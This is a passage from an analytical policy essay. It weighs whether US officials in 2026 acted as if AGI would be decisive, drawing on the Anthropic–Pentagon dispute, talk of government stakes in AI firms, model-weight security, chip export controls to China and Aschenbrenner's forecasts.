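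Hegseth wanted control over how the Pentagon used a finished model, and NSPM-11 later applied much the same principle to all vendors. He did not ask to direct Anthropic's research, own its weights or choose its other customers, though those powers would matter most to someone who expected the company to build AGI. He was also willing to do without Claude, telling Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors". That makes sense if several companies will continue to have similar models, but it would be reckless for an official who thought the first AGI would settle the contest with China, since Anthropic might build it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, leaving it less money to build better models.

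The government's conduct changed when Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Ten days later Amodei was at the White House to discuss working with the government on it, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Officials evidently wanted what Anthropic could build once they saw a capability nobody else offered. The June directives followed the same pattern.

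### Shares in the companies

On 5 June 2026, reporters asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. According to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026), he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the companies. He said this "would make them rich" and that people would then like AI better. He pointed to the 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the government had acquired the year before, and claimed the country had made about $50 billion on the deal.

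The idea had come partly from the industry. White House officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman for over a year (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns on to households. Trump's remarks surprised several other AI companies (Washington Examiner, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). The stakes under discussion ranged from 1% to 5% (Axios, *Trump*, 2026), while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock.

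Some people saw this as a step towards a state takeover. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, thought those who wanted to nationalise the companies had momentum, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Trump ruled out nationalisation in an interview TIME published on 1 October. When asked why the government did not take shares instead, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

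To nationalise a company, the state has to take ownership of it or at least run it. For example, the federal government ran the country's railways from December 1917 to March 1920 while private investors kept their shares. A 5% shareholder can do neither. Even with 10% of Intel, the government agreed to have no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. The Anthropic dispute was not nationalisation either. Hegseth used the government's power as a customer, and if he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, he would have forced Anthropic to sell to the government but left the company in its owners' hands. A president who wanted to go further would probably need Congress to authorise it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress, and the Supreme Court stopped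 him less than two months later.

Sanders's plan comes closer, since owning half the shares could bring control of the companies. But he was trying to share out the wealth from AI, and he also wanted to ban superintelligence.

Trump's purpose was similar, although the sums are small per person. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 for each American, and a yearly dividend would be a small fraction of it. Axios also noted that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. Shareholders gain when a company sells to more customers, so owning shares could make officials less willing to restrict sales for security reasons.

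### Security at the companies

The binding security rules for AI companies come with government contracts, and no federal law makes a company meet a security standard simply because it has trained a frontier model. To work on classified projects, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude also needed certification before agencies could use it for sensitive unclassified work. Congress added to these rules in the defence act of December 2025 by directing the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys.

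Contract rules mainly protect the government's data and the copies of a model that it uses. A spy could try to steal the newest Claude's weights from the systems Anthropic uses to train its models or serve ordinary customers. Anthropic decides how well to protect those systems, with whatever help it accepts through NSPM-11's partnerships for "willing" firms. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, which is more than the federal government requires of them in this respect.

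The federal government is much stricter about other dangerous technology in private hands. The owner of a nuclear power station must employ armed guards, and regulators test them with a mock attack at least once every three years, even though a power station holds nothing that would decide a contest between states.

A company has less reason to protect its models than the country does, because it bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $5 billion in lost sales and cost the country $500 billion in lost advantage. The developer might sensibly spend up to $5 billion to prevent it, but it would be worth far more to the country. Someone could therefore want the state to set a minimum security standard or pay for better protection, even if they trusted private firms to build AGI faster than any government. The government has done neither, which is stronger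 evidence than its small research budget that officials do not see AGI as a decisive asset.

### Selling chips to China

Advanced chips are the input to AI development that the United States can most easily withhold. Presidents have used controls on them since 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | What changed | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on speed and on the connections between chips | China could use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance |
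| October 2023 | New limits that also covered chips Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the old ones | Closing loopholes |
| January 2025 | Biden's worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | Stopping chips from reaching China through other countries |
| April and May 2025 | Trump halted sales of the H20, a slower chip made for China, and withdrew the Diffusion Rule | The H20 might go into Chinese supercomputers; the rule was too bureaucratic |
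| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue for the government | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Sales of the much faster H200 allowed to approved customers, with 25% for the government | Jobs, manufacturing and revenue |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Closing the rental loophole |

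Allowing sales of the H200 was the largest relaxation. Regulators calculate a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The 2023 limit is 4,800. The H20 scores 2,368, while the H200 scores more than 15,800, over three times the limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, the chip Biden's reporting thresholds were based on, so 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than such a run. If each chip cost $30,000, a Chinese company would pay $3 billion for 100,000 of them, and the US government would collect $750 million. Officials who thought AGI decisive would not let a rival buy the means to build it at that price,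 and probably would not at any price.

Officials had a better argument for selling chips to China than the money. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". If they wrote their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would find it harder to win customers and improve its own chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

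The strength of this argument depends on how long the contest will last. In a twenty-year race for market share, a dependent rival may well be better than an independent one. But if the contest might be settled by 2028, the rival gets the chips in time to use them, while the benefit of slowing Huawei comes too late. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that they took the longer view and valued their own chip industry more than a quick gain in computing power.

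At least some of the relaxations were deliberate. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed its ban on the H20 after only three months. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Trump still kept Nvidia's newest chips out of the H200 arrangement, so he was restricting China's access to computing power while also allowing sales of it.

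The administration tightened its chip policy again in November 2026. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November, the Commerce Department began to close this loophole by requiring licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to such companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). Trump was about to meet Xi (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)), so the administration was willing to risk some annoyance in Beijing. But the loophole had been open for four years, and officials can still grant licences under the new rule.

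The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive following Huang's resignation, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Nvidia, rather than the government, thus chose to end the most important sale of AI hardware to China. The government had been collecting a share of the proceeds.

### The four kinds of conduct together

| Conduct | What a believer would probably do | What officials had done by December 2026 | Could the president have done much more without Congress? |
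|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pay at least for the security and testing that companies neglect | A few billion dollars a year for research, plus military AI | No |
| Control | Gain a say over who builds AGI, how, and for whom | Fought over terms of use and talked about small stakes | To some extent, through contracts and export licences |
| Guarding | Set a minimum standard for every frontier developer | Rules for contractors and voluntary help for others | To some extent, by making protection of weights a condition of federal contracts |
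| Denial | Stop selling rivals advanced chips and close the ways round the ban | Withheld the newest chips, sold older ones and left rentals open until November 2026 | Yes |

The last column matters because officials can't be blamed for failing to do what only Congress can do. Existing law already let the president restrict chip exports, and Trump used that power both to tighten and to loosen restrictions within four months in 2025. Denial is therefore the best of the four tests of what the White House believed.

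### Reasons a believer might hold back

Officials might have a secret AGI programme, but the size of the American intelligence budget limits how much they could hide. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested about $115 billion for all civilian and military intelligence work. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would use up most of that. A plan to take over a laboratory in an emergency would be much easier to hide, because it costs almost nothing until someone carries it out.

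Secrecy might explain some sales to a rival, but not the sale of AI chips to China, because everyone already knew that the United States wanted them. In 1943, by contrast, the Manhattan Project let the Soviet Union buy several hundred pounds of uranium compounds, partly because a refusal would have revealed American interest in uranium. Those amounts were also far too small for a bomb programme, which needed many tons.

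A second possibility is that officials believed AGI to be decisive but couldn't act on the belief. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, described his own time in office in somewhat similar terms, although he did not say that AGI would be decisive. Congress controls the money, few officials understand frontier models, and the courts can block a seizure. These limits explain the lack of funding quite well and the weak security rules in part. They don't explain the decision on chips, because nobody forced Trump to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. He may have wanted something else from China more urgently, such as the rare earth metals that American factories need and China had restricted in 2025, but in that case he did not rank a lead in AGI very high.

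Some officials were convinced that private companies win technological races faster than governments. By 2026 they had good evidence for this, since American companies led the world and were spending on a scale that Congress would never have approved. An official who held this view could think AGI decisive and still reject public funding and public control. But that official would also have to worry about theft and about selling chips to the rival, since both help the rival catch up however fast American companies move. The view therefore explains the government's record on funding and control, but not its record on preventing theft and restricting chip sales.

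The last possibility is that officials had thought about AGI and concluded that it would spread too quickly to be decisive. If a rival will have its own AGI within a year or two whatever Washington does, the sensible course is to adopt AI quickly, repair vulnerable software and sell widely. The administration's policy was close to this. David Sacks made a similar argument in August 2025, saying that the leading models were staying level with one another. James Fearon's argument that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other leads to much the same policy.

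On this view, officials didn't think AGI decisive, but not because they had failed to understand the stakes. That probably describes Sacks and some of his colleagues. It is harder to attribute to the government as a whole, which acted too inconsistently. A government that expected AI to spread regardless of policy would have had little reason to cut foreigners off from Mythos in June or to restrict the rental of chips in November. Officials seem instead to have disagreed, with different ones prevailing at different times. Technopolis News reported that the H200 arrangement infuriated those who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, so at least some people in Washington were arguing for the policy that someone who thought AGI decisive would choose.

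Each of these explanations makes the conduct somewhat less surprising for a government that thought AGI decisive, but none explains the chip sales well. In the earlier example, the chance that such a government would act this way should therefore perhaps rise only from one in ten to two in ten, which gives about a 7% chance that the officials who mattered thought AGI decisive. The starting figure of 20% was only an assumption, but the conduct should lower almost anyone's estimate.

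### Aschenbrenner's timetable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of when this conduct would change. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that by 2027 or 2028 there would be "some form of government AGI project". He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, because it would be too important to national defence and too tempting a target for foreign spies.

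He did not expect the government to buy the companies outright. It might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the laboratories might "voluntarily" agree to merge into a national effort. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner was roughly right about how alarmed officials would become. In 2026, they summoned bankers over a single model, reviewed others before release and set up a task force that reported to the president. He was also right that cooperation might be voluntary in name only, as OpenAI found when officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 one at a time. But he had assumed that once officials saw what the models could do, they would conclude that the country had to build superintelligence first and keep it safe. Instead they treated each danger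 as it appeared, and Jay Clayton's task force planned to rely on existing law.

His forecast could still prove right, since he gave the government until 2028. But by December 2026 there was no merger, no secure site and no request for money on anything like the scale he described, and the president had said he would not nationalise the laboratories. The next chance to ask for the money was the president's budget for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027.
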